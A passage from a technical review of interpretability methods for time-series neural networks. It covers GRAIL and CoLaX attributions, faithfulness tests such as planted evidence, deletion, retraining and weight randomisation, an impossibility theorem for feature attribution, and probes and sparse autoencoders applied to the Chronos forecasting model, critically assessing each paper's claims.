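is the part of the logit that disappears when GRAIL rebuilds the signal from all its features. Menadjiev and colleagues add another player to each region for whatever the named features leave out, and then report a residual of 0.000 on every dataset. That result follows from the design and provides no evidence that the named features match what the network uses. On FordA, a dataset of engine-sensor recordings, only 18 per cent of the attribution went to named features with the default generator. The attribution was complete, but most of it still had no name.

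GRAIL's explanations are also limited by which features have names. In one example, the network detects a premature beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers. GRAIL attributes 5.70 of the logit to the QRS complex, including 4.16 to its raised level. Cardiologists recognise such beats partly by their wide QRS complex, but the general-purpose features don't include width. If the network had measured width, GRAIL would have had to attribute its contribution to other features or to the unnamed remainder. A separate set of features for ECGs does include width.

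GRAIL can also score information that isn't part of the signal. For a network that diagnoses left-ventricular hypertrophy, the patient's age had an average influence of 1.66 on the logit, compared with 1.43 for the QRS complex and 0.24 for sex. Changing only the age to the group's median lowered the logit by 1.15 on average, close to GRAIL's average signed score of 1.27 for age. This is perhaps the paper's most useful result, because a map of the ECG alone would not have shown how strongly the network relies on age.

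### GRAIL under two kinds of removal

Menadjiev and colleagues compared GRAIL with twelve other methods on six families of data: two synthetic, two of ECGs and two of industrial sensors. They explained between 20 and 100 recordings from each family. They measured faithfulness by the rank correlation between the importance a method assigns to each part and the effect of removing that part. The correlation is 1 if both rank the parts in exactly the same order.

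Parts of the input were removed in two ways. On-manifold removal uses GRAIL's generator so that the altered signal still looks like real data. Off-manifold removal splices in a replacement without requiring the result to look real.

| Data | Recordings | GRAIL, on-manifold | Best rival, on-manifold | GRAIL, off-manifold | Best rival, off-manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 30 | 0.872 | −0.114 | −0.184 | 0.568 |
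| Synthetic with patient-like variables | 30 | 0.921 | 0.646 | 0.219 | 0.385 |
| ECG | 100 | 0.828 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.517 |
| LUDB (ECG with age and sex) | 20 | 0.657 | 0.463 | 0.535 | 0.611 |
| FordA (engine sensor) | 24 | 0.864 | 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.410 |
| Wafer (semiconductor sensor) | 24 | 0.542 | 0.113 | −0.079 | 0.335 |

GRAIL has the highest on-manifold score in every row, and on Wafer a version that finds its own regions did even better, with 0.774. But GRAIL is not the best method off-manifold on any of the four real datasets, which contradicts the paper's claim that it "still wins on real data under the comparators' own operator", meaning off-manifold removal. Eight of the twelve other methods score higher than GRAIL on ECG, led by a version of WindowSHAP with 0.517, and all twelve score higher on FordA.

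The claim rests on comparing GRAIL with only two other methods on the ECG data. GRAIL scored 0.028 lower than one and 0.039 higher than the other, and Menadjiev and colleagues treat these differences as statistically insignificant. In their conclusion, they write only that GRAIL "almost reaches" the off-manifold performance of other methods on ECGs, which is closer to what they found.

The on-manifold scores also need caution. GRAIL calculates its attributions by redrawing regions with a generator, and the on-manifold test measures the effect of redrawing regions with that same generator. The rival methods are therefore scored on a kind of removal they never used. Menadjiev and colleagues warn that off-manifold tests favour methods that remove evidence in the same way, and the same objection applies to their on-manifold test. The high scores show that GRAIL ranks the effects of its own replacements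 consistently, but not that those replacements are the right ones.

Changing the generator changes both scores. On synthetic data, the Gaussian process scored 0.662 on-manifold and −0.092 off-manifold. A variational autoencoder, a network trained to generate new examples, scored 0.610 and 0.335. A diffusion model, which builds examples by gradually removing noise, scored 0.430 and 0.439, though it used fewer samples. Using a generated replacement therefore still means choosing a baseline. The Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates were also poorly calibrated, scoring between 0.23 and 0.40 on a check where a well-calibrated generator would score close to 0.

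GRAIL's realism is also limited to one region at a time, because it redraws a region from that region's features and the adjacent samples without using the other leads. It can therefore combine a newly drawn normal QRS complex in one lead with the original abnormal QRS complex in another, although both leads record the same heartbeat. The network's training data may never have included such a combination.

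GRAIL takes about 12.5 seconds to explain one ECG heartbeat. A second network that imitates its attributions takes 0.035 seconds, but scores 0.776 on-manifold, compared with 0.828 for the full calculation. Menadjiev and colleagues have not yet tested whether either version helps cardiologists and name a user study as their next step.

### Segments that depend on the rest of the signal

GRAIL's regions suit heartbeats because cardiologists already have names for them. Many other signals have no agreed regions, so the method has to find its own. In *CoLaX*, Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026) argue that the search should use the whole series, because the same short pattern can mean different things in different contexts. For example, a burst of rapid heartbeats is less surprising during exercise than at rest.

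CoLaX trains a separate network to recognise recurring short patterns and the broader conditions in which they occur. For each series, this network proposes segments likely to matter in that context. CoLaX then replaces segments with straight lines and uses the resulting outputs of the network under study to calculate each segment's Shapley value.

CoLaX ranked relevant readings much better than earlier methods on four synthetic datasets in which identical patterns can have different meanings. On one of these, MCC-E, the area under its precision–recall curve was 0.933, compared with 0.641 for ShapeX, an earlier method that also scores recurring shapes. TimeX++ (0.368) did about as well as integrated gradients (0.363) on MCC-E and clearly better on the other three datasets. When Zhang and colleagues gave each pattern a fixed weight instead of one that depends on the series, CoLaX's average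 score across the four datasets fell from 0.888 to 0.637.

The gain is much smaller on ECGs. CoLaX scored 0.741 and ShapeX 0.723, but ShapeX did better on two related measures that average precision and recall over different cut-offs. The evidence therefore supports using context mainly where a pattern's meaning is known to depend on it.

CoLaX also depends on the network that proposes the segments. That network learns from the correct labels to select patterns that distinguish the classes, whether or not the network under study uses them. Any reading outside the proposed segments gets a score of zero. If a diagnostic network relied on an artefact at the end of a recording, and CoLaX proposed only the QRS complex and the T wave, the map would look medically sensible but omit the artefact.

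## Testing whether an attribution is true to the network

Checking an attribution map directly would require knowing which readings the network uses and how much each contributes. Nobody knows this for a trained network, and with that knowledge, attribution methods would be unnecessary. Expert markings cannot replace it, because the network's diagnosis may depend on readings that a cardiologist would not mark.

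*Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) scores attribution maps by how well they agree with experts' markings. It projects the attributions for an ECG's twelve leads onto CineECG, a path through the heart's anatomy. The projected maps agreed with the markings more closely than the original time-based maps did. The projection averages over the leads, which removes noise but could also hide a network's reliance on a fault in one lead. The closer agreement may help a cardiologist read the map, but it isn't evidence that the map is more faithful to the network.

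Researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly. They can place known evidence in artificial data, delete the readings that an attribution map ranks highest, or randomize the network's weights and see whether the map changes.

### Planting the evidence

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, built 70 synthetic datasets in which they knew where the evidence was. Each series has 50 channels and 50 time steps, or 2,500 readings. The background comes from a random process, such as pure noise or a noisy sine wave. In most designs, they added 1 to every reading in a chosen region for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. This region is a block in the centre in the Middle Box datasets, and its position varies in the Moving Box datasets. Other designs confine the evidence to a few time steps or a few channels.

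They trained four kinds of network: a long short-term memory network, a variant of it with attention, a convolutional network for long sequences and a transformer. Using only networks that were right more than 95 per cent of the time, they compared ten attribution methods with a random ranking. Precision is the share of an attribution map's highlights that is planted evidence, and recall is the share of the planted evidence that the map highlights.

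Ismail and colleagues found that the methods often identified the right time steps but not which channels mattered at those steps, so recall across channels was high and precision was low. For example, if 10 of the 50 channels carry evidence at step 25 and a map highlights all 50, its recall at that step is 100 per cent but its precision is only 20 per cent. The choice of network affected the scores more than the choice of attribution method, and for the long short-term memory network the maps were hard to distinguish from random rankings.

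The confusion largely disappeared when they rearranged the same data as a single channel, or treated it as an image and used an image network. They leave the mechanism open. Part of the cause is probably that each filter in a convolutional network for time series combines all 50 channels at once. By the chain rule, the derivatives for all the channels at one time step then share factors from the layers above, so they tend to be large or small together.

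Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores time steps and channels separately. It sets all channels at step $t$ to zero, computes the attribution map again, and adds up how much the map changes:

$$\Delta_t = \sum_{i,s} \big|R_{i,s}(X) - R_{i,s}(X^{(t)})\big|,$$

where $R$ is the map, $X$ the original series and $X^{(t)}$ the series with step $t$ removed. If $\Delta_t$ exceeds a threshold, the method removes one channel at a time and computes a channel score $\Delta_i$ in the same way. The final score of a reading is $\Delta_i \times \Delta_t$.

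For the convolutional network, rescaling raised the gradient's area under the precision–recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 on Middle Box and from 0.225 to 0.335 on Moving Box, though both scores are still far from a perfect 1. Rescaling also takes much more computation, since an ECG with 5,000 time points would need 5,000 extra maps for the time scores alone.

The method may also suit these datasets unusually well. The published formula removes a channel by setting it to zero at every step, so each channel has only one score for the whole series. If temperature matters at step 10 and torque at step 30, multiplying channel scores by step scores also highlights temperature at step 30 and torque at step 10. This error doesn't show up when the evidence is a rectangular block, because every channel in the block matters at every step in it.

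### What the network does with planted evidence

An accurate attribution can score low on such a test, because the test assumes that the network uses all the planted evidence. In the larger Middle Box datasets, more than 35 per cent of the readings, or about 900 of the 2,500, carry evidence. With independent noise of standard deviation 1, the average of nine of them identifies the class 99.9 per cent of the time. A network that used only those nine would be very accurate, but a perfect attribution map of it would have a recall of 1 per cent. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a network may not need all the informative readings.

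*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents a software package that plants patterns in artificial time series, records where they are, and scores attribution maps against those locations. One score is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the planted window. A simpler one checks whether the highest-ranked reading is inside it. Baer warns that generating the data can accidentally create other differences between the classes, which a network could learn instead of the planted patterns.

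For example, suppose a researcher adds a pulse to 30 of 100 noisy readings in one class and an oscillation in the other, then shifts each series to a mean of zero. If the pulse averages 1.5, it raises the mean of the series by 0.45, so the shift lowers the other 70 readings by that amount. The oscillation averages zero, so it has no such effect. A network could then identify the class from the 70 background readings alone, because their average is about −0.45 in one class and 0 in the other, with variation of less than 0.1. A faithful map of that network would highlight the background and fail the test. The worked example in *xaitimesynth* also contrasts a pulse with an oscillation and standardises the series, so it may contain this shortcut.

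*TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer comparison on four synthetic datasets. On SeqComb-UV, a random ranking scored 0.23, attention weights 0.24, KernelSHAP 0.30, integrated gradients 0.36 and TimeX++ 0.85. The paper's own network, also called TimeSliver, has built-in attributions and scored 0.97. Attention weights did not beat the random ranking by more than 0.01 on any of the four datasets.

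The comparison with TimeSliver is not quite fair, because its attributions explain its own predictions, while most of the other methods explain a separate convolutional network. If TimeSliver relied more on the planted patterns than that network did, it would score higher even if all the attributions were equally faithful. The choice of network may also explain some differences between studies, since Zheng and colleagues reported a score of 0.576 for integrated gradients on the same dataset when they explained a transformer.

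### Deleting what the map highlights

Real recordings have no planted evidence, but a researcher can delete the readings that a map ranks highest and watch the network's output. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, use a version that deletes readings in two orders, from the highest-ranked down and from the lowest-ranked up. The degradation score is the average gap between the two resulting probabilities:

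$$DS = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big(p_k^{\text{low first}} - p_k^{\text{high first}}\big).$$

Suppose the network's predicted probability of an anomaly falls to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 as a researcher deletes the three highest-ranked stretches one by one, but only to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 when she starts with the lowest-ranked ones. The gaps are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, so the score, which is the average gap, is 0.43. An uninformative map would score about 0. Comparing the two orders matters because some replacement values disturb a network wherever they appear.

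The comparison doesn't solve the main difficulty, which is that a series with missing stretches may be unlike anything in the training data. As Ismail and colleagues note, citing Hooker and others, the network may then fail because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the evidence is gone. They avoided this in their own experiments by drawing the replacements from the process that generated the background. Nobody knows that process for a real ECG, and the GRAIL results showed that the ranking of methods can depend on how a region is removed.

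Even with suitable replacements for the deleted readings, the deletion and planted-evidence tests often disagreed. In most cases, the methods that caused the steepest fall in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* that deletion measures what the network relies on, while planted evidence measures whether a map locates the planted pattern, though one would expect the two to agree. If a network depends on only a few readings, a map that marks just those could cause a steep fall in accuracy and still have low recall. Low precision is harder to explain this way, because those readings should still lie inside the planted region.

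Deletion scores also differ between classes. In their earlier paper, Baer and colleagues tested five attribution methods on two convolutional networks and four datasets, with 300 test series from each class. For one network on FordA, the engine-sensor data, integrated gradients had an average score of 0.173 when zeros replaced the deleted readings. Subtracting half the difference between the two classes' average scores reduced this to 0.000, so one class must have scored about 0.35 and the other about 0.

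Their explanation is that networks learn to associate certain replacement values with a class. In the machine data, for instance, replacing some readings of a normal series with its average would leave a series that still looks normal, whichever readings the researcher chose. Every map, good or bad, would then score about 0 on normal series. Because 83 per cent of the machine series are normal, these scores would dominate the overall average.

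The size of the effect depends on the replacement. For a network trained on Wafer, the semiconductor data, Baer and colleagues gave the same occlusion maps these scores:

| Replacement for the deleted readings | Score of the occlusion maps |
|---|---|
| Average of the preceding readings | 0.329 |
| Zero | 0.138 |
| Uniform random noise | 0.034 |
| Gaussian random noise | Below zero |

A score below zero would normally mean that the maps rank the readings in the wrong order. Here all four rows use the same maps and the same network, so the differences in score come from the test.

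A method's deletion score also depends on whether the researcher deletes scattered readings or a continuous stretch. Löffler and colleagues tried both on nine attribution methods. GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from the activations of a late convolutional layer, was among the best when they deleted individual readings but scored comparatively low when they deleted stretches. Integrated gradients did worse than average on individual readings, but it was among the better methods in the tests by Baer and colleagues. Researchers therefore need to report a deletion score with the replacement value, the size of the deleted pieces and a separate result for each class.

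### Retraining on what is left

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2019) proposes a way to avoid testing a network on inputs unlike its training data. The method, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the highest-ranked inputs from every training and test example, then trains a new network on the modified training set so that the test examples resemble what it was trained on. If the new network is still much less accurate than the original, the deleted inputs must have held information that the remaining ones lack.

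But retraining tests the information in the data, not the network that the map describes. Suppose that network uses only $x_1$, and $x_2$ is an exact copy. A faithful map assigns all the importance to $x_1$. If a researcher deletes $x_1$ and retrains, the new network can use $x_2$ and be just as accurate, so the faithful map looks worthless. This problem is likely for time series because neighbouring readings are often nearly identical.

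Pandey and colleagues reversed the procedure. They kept only the highest-ranked readings, set the rest to zero, and trained four kinds of network on what remained. They repeated this, keeping more readings each time, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A score of 100 would mean perfect accuracy no matter how few readings they kept.

| Method | Sleep recordings | Engine sensor (FordA) | Animal sounds |
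|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 62.7 | 73.9 | 67.9 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9 | 67.8 | 72.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.2 | 93.7 | 63.7 |
| TimeX++ | 74.1 | 87.9 | 73.2 |
| TimeSliver | 84.0 | 93.9 | 74.3 |

TimeSliver scores highest on all three datasets, although its lead over integrated gradients is small on the first two. Integrated gradients beats TimeX++ by a wide margin on those two, even though TimeX++ ranked higher on the planted patterns. On the animal sounds, integrated gradients does worse than a random ranking.

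Some of these scores look too good. The FordA result for integrated gradients implies that the new networks averaged 98.6 per cent accuracy when they had between 20 and 100 per cent of the readings. Baer and colleagues trained two networks on complete FordA recordings, with a different split of the data, and these reached only 93.7 and 95.2 per cent. Pandey and colleagues report that accuracy on the sleep recordings fell sharply when they restored the last of the readings, and they conclude that some segments count against the correct class.

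Another possible explanation is that the selection of readings reveals the class. The original network's map depends on the class it predicted. If the maps for faulty engines mostly keep high readings and the maps for healthy ones mostly keep low readings, a new network can tell the classes apart by the sign of the remaining readings, even if the full recordings contain no such difference. Restoring every reading would remove this clue, and accuracy would fall. To help separate the two explanations, one could train a network on only the positions the map selected, without the readings, and test whether it can still predict the class.

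### Scrambling the weights

A faithful attribution map must depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This makes the network's predictions worthless, so if the map still looks like the original, it cannot reveal much about what the network learned.

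Löffler and colleagues repeated the test on time series, using two kinds of convolutional network and six datasets. After scrambling, the maps from plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP changed considerably, but layer-wise relevance propagation and two methods based on guided backpropagation often gave similar maps. (LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of one input, and guided backpropagation discards negative gradients during the backward pass.) Löffler and colleagues describe this as a replication of the earlier findings. However, relevance propagation had done much better than integrated gradients when Vielhaben and colleagues tested time points on spoken digits, so a method can fail one test and do well on another.

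A faithful attribution method can fail this test, because the data can make the maps for the trained and random networks look alike. If a series is flat except for one large spike, the spike will probably dominate the activations of both networks, and faithful maps would highlight it in both cases. Löffler and colleagues advise against relying on this test alone, citing work by Yona and Greenfeld that shows the result depends on the data distribution.

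Passing the test proves even less. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would pass, because its map would change completely when the weights were scrambled, but neither map would explain anything.

### A proof about attributions that add up

These tests examine particular maps, so a better method might still pass them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, later published in PNAS) proves a limit that applies to all methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. Linearity, as the paper defines it, means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

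In the following example of the problem, three networks use only one temperature reading. The reading is 5 degrees and the baseline is 0. Each network's output is linear between the temperatures in the table.

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 4 | Output at 5 | Output at 6 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Falling | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

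By completeness, the attribution is the output at 5 minus the output at 0, which is 2 for all three networks. But a slightly higher temperature would raise one network's output, lower another's and leave the third's unchanged, so an engineer who sees only the attribution can't tell which network she has.

The theorem generalises this example to any two ways the output might respond to changes in one input near its current value. If the conditions below hold, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution is guaranteed to distinguish the two better than guessing. In the terms used for medical tests, sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

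One condition is that the input can vary continuously and the baseline puts some weight outside the range of changes being considered. The other is that the possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Even moderately sized ReLU networks, which set negative values to zero, can compute such functions. Linear models can't, and their attributions are reliable.

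The theorem covers every model that meets its conditions, including ones that training might never produce, so it doesn't show how often the attributions mislead in practice. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested how well the attributions could predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the network was sensitive to that input at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The experiments did not include time series, so how often the attributions mislead there is still an open question.

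The result rules out two common ways of reading these maps. A positive attribution for temperature doesn't guarantee that cooling the machine would lower the predicted risk, and an attribution of zero for pressure doesn't guarantee that the network ignores pressure. An engineer therefore can't use a zero attribution to show that the network doesn't rely on a sensor it shouldn't use. She needs more information about the network to be sure of either conclusion.

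Attributions still have other uses. A complete attribution splits the difference in output between the input and the baseline among the input's features. The plain gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change to the input, and anyone who can run the network can test a larger change directly.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs a direct test needs. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and we want to know whether changing one input by up to 5 per cent ever moves the output by more than 1 per cent. If it does, each random change has at least a 0.4 probability of showing it, so five runs detect it 92 per cent of the time. For ten inputs that vary together, the probability falls to $0.4^{10}$, and detecting the effect 90 per cent of the time takes about 20,000 runs. By the same calculation, the 60 readings of a QRS complex would need more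 than $10^{24}$ runs.

No one can test every possible change to a heartbeat, but a cardiologist rarely needs that. She might want to know whether the network's diagnosis would change if the QRS complex were 20 milliseconds narrower. Someone can make that change and run the network once on the altered heartbeat, though they still have to make it realistic.

### Whether maps improve decisions

None of the tests described so far requires showing a map to anyone. Baer and colleagues call evaluation with people a direct way to assess whether explanations are useful, but say it is hard to scale and may depend on the field. *UniCoMTE* (2025), a framework for explaining ECG classifiers, says that clinicians can find attribution maps hard to interpret and act on, especially when the maps don't clearly show known physiological patterns. That is a good reason to study how clinicians use the maps, but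 neither this difficulty nor agreement with expert markings shows whether the maps make clinicians' decisions better or worse. Menadjiev and colleagues had not yet carried out their planned user study of GRAIL.

A suitable study would give some cardiologists the network's diagnosis alone and others the diagnosis with a map, then count how many patients each group diagnosed correctly. It would need to include recordings the network misdiagnoses. For these, a faithful map might expose the error by highlighting an artefact at the end of the recording. If an unfaithful map always highlighted the QRS complex, it would make the wrong diagnosis look well founded, and the cardiologists might accept it more often than they would without a map.

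## Searching the inside of the network for features with a name

An attribution map doesn't show which property of a reading the network used, so researchers also examine the network's activations, the values it computes between input and output. Some try to work out what each of the network's filters detects. Others start from a known concept, such as a trend, and look for it in the activations.

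### Ranking and grouping filters

*TSViz* was an early attempt to describe a time-series network filter by filter. Siddiqui and colleagues scored each filter by how strongly the output $y$ responds to it, using the same derivatives as in their attribution maps:

$$I_{\text{filter}} = \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i}\right|,$$

where $z_i$ is the filter's value at position $i$ before the network sets negative values to zero. They averaged this score over the training set. To check the ranking, they set the weights of one filter at a time to zero in their internet-traffic forecaster and measured how much the squared error grew.

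| Layer | Without its least influential filter | Without its most influential filter |
|---|---|---|
| First | +0.05% | +222% |
| Second | 0% | +381% |
| Third | 0% | +8,002% |

Siddiqui and colleagues point out that deleting a filter also lowers the average output, so part of the damage could be a constant offset, which adding the same number to every forecast would correct. But a constant offset can't be larger than the mean absolute error, which was 0.248 without the third-layer filter, so its square accounts for at most 0.061 of the squared error of 0.130. The rest varied from one series to another, so the filter must have carried information about the traffic. The zeros in the table are weaker evidence, because a filter that is never active has a score of zero and deleting it changes nothing.

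The test shows that the forecaster depends on the third-layer filter, but not what the filter detects. The error might grow just as much whether the filter measured the current level of traffic, its recent rise or its daily cycle.

The score also depends on the scale of a filter's activations, which is arbitrary. If the activations are ten times larger and the next layer compensates, the filter's score is ten times smaller, even though deleting the filter would have the same effect.

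To find filters that behave alike, Siddiqui and colleagues compared their activations using dynamic time warping, which stretches two sequences to find their best match. The activations (0, 0, 8, 0) and (0, 8, 0, 0) match perfectly after stretching, so their distance is 0. They then grouped the filters with a clustering algorithm that repeatedly merges the closest groups. But a filter that detects spikes and one that detects high temperatures can both produce a single bump on the same series, so we can't name a filter's feature from its cluster either.

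### Changing the input until the network responds

Another way to study a network is to keep its weights fixed and adjust the input by gradient descent until the network gives a chosen output. Siddiqui and colleagues call this inverse optimisation. They started with random noise, which the anomaly classifier rated as 8.34 per cent likely to be anomalous. After 1,000 small steps, the probability was 99.88 per cent. The steps added sharp spikes to the series but left the pressure channel, where anomalies never occur, almost unchanged. An engineer can recognise a spike in a plot, so this method comes closer than filter scores to finding a feature with a name.

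The same procedure moved the traffic forecaster's output from −0.50 to −0.96. Like the adversarial attack, it worked mainly through the channel of step-to-step changes, which had looked unimportant in the gradient map. But that channel is computed from the traffic channel, so an input in which the two disagree could never come from a real recording. The experiment shows that the forecaster is sensitive to the channel of changes, but not how much that sensitivity matters for traffic that could occur.

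Activation maximisation applies the same idea to a class score or a single unit. Schlegel, Keim and Sutter (2024), in *Finding the DeepDream for Time Series*, start from the standard objective

$$\max_x\; S(x) - \lambda \lVert x\rVert^2,$$

where $S$ is the score and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large values. For a linear score with weights $w$, the best input is $w/(2\lambda)$, a scaled copy of the weights. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the spike filter's best input is −1, 2, −1. Without the penalty there is no best input, because doubling the series always doubles the score.

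In a deep network, searching for an input with a high score often produces noise, because many tiny changes with the right signs can raise the score as much as a recognisable pattern can. Schlegel and colleagues therefore keep the values within the range of the training data, blur the series and penalise differences between neighbouring readings. They also start from a real series and aim for a chosen high score instead of the highest possible one.

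These remedies make the result look more realistic, but they can also hide what the network detects. If the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring values, the spike 5, 9, 5 has a penalty of 32, while the ramp 5, 7, 9 has a penalty of 8. A strong penalty would replace the input that most activates a spike detector with a smoother one. An engineer looking at a smooth curve would have to check whether the smoothness came from the network or from the penalty.

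### Looking for a known concept

A linear probe is a simple model that tries to predict a known quantity from a network's activations. Researchers generate series with, say, known slopes, run them through the network, and fit

$$\hat\theta = Wh + b,$$

where $h$ holds the activations of one layer and $\hat\theta$ is the estimated slope. If the estimate is accurate on new series, the layer contains the slope in a form that a weighted sum can recover. The probe doesn't need a separate unit for the concept. It would recover a temperature feature $t$ even from two units that hold only its sum with a torque feature, $s = t + q$, and the difference, $d = t - q$.

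In *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025) used seven kinds of synthetic series to probe Chronos and MOMENT, two large models trained on many kinds of series. The slope of a trend, the size of a level shift and the dependence of each reading on the last were easy to recover, usually by the second layer. Changes in variance became easier to recover in deeper layers. Frequencies and distortions of the time axis were the hardest to recover, so a label such as "fast oscillation" may not correspond to any single direction.

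Pandey, Neog and Jajoo also tested whether the activations for a series with two patterns are close to the sum of the activations for each pattern alone. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was close to 1 in most layers. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98 although they differ in the one coordinate that could distinguish two patterns. When the researchers measured distances instead, the sum fitted much less well for series that combined a frequency pattern with a level shift. Their probes also became less accurate on mixed series, which are closer to real recordings.

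A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. Suppose the next layer computes $(s - d)/2$, which is the torque alone. The probe still recovers the temperature perfectly, but the temperature has no effect on the output. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives an example from a trained language model. Probes distinguished short-term from long-term preferences with about 80 per cent accuracy at the first layer and 99.2 per cent at layer 26 of 36, but interventions worked best at a different layer from the most accurate probe.

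An intervention tests whether the network responds to a concept, such as trend. A common method subtracts the average activations for series without a trend from the average for series with one. It then adds a multiple of this difference, called the concept direction, to the activations of a new series. If the forecast starts to rise, the direction affects the output. *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* studies periodicity and trend, and Pandey, Neog and Jajoo describe it as steering forecasts through such concepts.

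An intervention can change a network's output as intended and still mislead us about how the network normally computes that output. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a counterexample found by Makelov and others. In a small version of it, one hidden value is 1 for series with a trend and 0 for the rest, but it has no effect on the next layer. A second value is 0 for every real series, but the next layer multiplies it by 10. An engineer takes the direction (1, 1) and copies the component along it from a trending series, (1, 0), into a flat one, (0, 0). The flat series now has the hidden values (0.5, 0.5), and the output rises by 5, but only because of the second value, which the network never uses on real data.

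### How a sparse autoencoder works

Probes and concept directions can find only concepts that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without a list of concepts. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a few active entries from a large dictionary, then tries to rebuild the vector from those entries:

$$z = \max(0,\, W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

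Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and $z$ says how strongly each direction is active. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_j|,$$

where the first term punishes poor reconstruction and the second favours codes with few and small entries.

The second term matters because a large dictionary can rebuild the same activations in many ways. If two hidden values represent a spike, a level shift and an oscillation as equal-length directions 120 degrees apart, the three directions add up to zero. The codes (1, 0, 0) and (1.3, 0.3, 0.3) therefore produce the same activations, but their entries add up to 1 and 1.9, so the penalty is smaller for the first. The penalty also makes active entries too small. If the correct strength is 1, the minimum of $(1 - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is at $1 - \lambda/2$, or 0.9 for $\lambda = 0.2$. A TopK autoencoder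 avoids this shrinkage by keeping only the $k$ largest entries instead of using a penalty.

After training, a researcher finds the inputs that activate an entry most, labels the entry, and alters or deletes it to see how the output changes. The training objective does not require that an entry have a meaning or that the original network use it.

### Features inside a forecasting model

In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on Chronos-T5-Large, a model with 710 million parameters. Its encoder reads the past series and its decoder produces the forecast, and each has 24 layers. Mishra took activations from six places: encoder layers 5, 11 and 23, decoder layers 11 and 23, and the point in decoder layer 11 where information from the encoder arrives. Each autoencoder turned 1,024 activations into 8,192 features, of which 64 could be active at once.

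Mishra ran synthetic series with known properties through the model and labelled each feature with the property that correlated best with its activation. If no correlation was strong enough, the feature was marked "unknown" instead. Only 17.2 per cent of the 49,152 features got a label. The share was 25.8 per cent at encoder layer 11, where the most common label was upward level shifts, and 59.8 per cent at layer 23, where it was seasonality.

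Some of the labels may be wrong. At layer 11, 1,024 features were labeled "level shift up" and fewer than ten "level shift down". It would be strange for a general forecaster to detect shifts in only one direction. A series that has shifted upwards ends at high values, so a feature that responds to any high reading could correlate with upward shifts and be mislabeled.

To test whether the features matter, Mishra deleted 392 of them, one at a time, at the three encoder layers and measured the change in the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), an error measure for forecasts that give a range of outcomes. Every deletion increased the error, and Mishra concludes that every tested feature is causally relevant. At layer 11, the median increase was 1.26 and the largest was 38.61.

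That conclusion doesn't follow from the published procedure. Each deletion replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and Mishra compared the result with the untouched model. Every measured increase therefore includes the damage from imperfect reconstruction. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the reconstruction error and changing only the feature:

$$h' = h + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z),$$

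where $h$ holds the original activations, $z$ is the original code and $z'$ is the code without the feature.

The results at layer 23 suggest that reconstruction caused most of the increase in error there. In the larger of two experiments, deleting each of 200 features on its own increased the error by an average of 2.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. But when Mishra deleted the features cumulatively, the error went from 3.59 to 3.58. If each feature contributed 2.37, deleting all 200 should have made a large difference. Mishra suggests that the final encoder layer contains features that are redundant or poorly suited to the test data, which may also be true but doesn't explain why so many different features had almost the same effect.

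The evidence at layer 11 is better. A fixed increase from reconstruction error can't be larger than the smallest increase measured, so it can't explain an increase of 38.61 when half of the features produced increases of 1.26 or less. At least a few features there affect the forecast strongly. Layer 11 also has many features labelled as level shifts, so Mishra argues that Chronos relies on detecting abrupt changes. But both findings are about the layer as a whole. Mishra doesn't report a label for the feature with the largest effect, and about three quarters of the features at that layer have no label.

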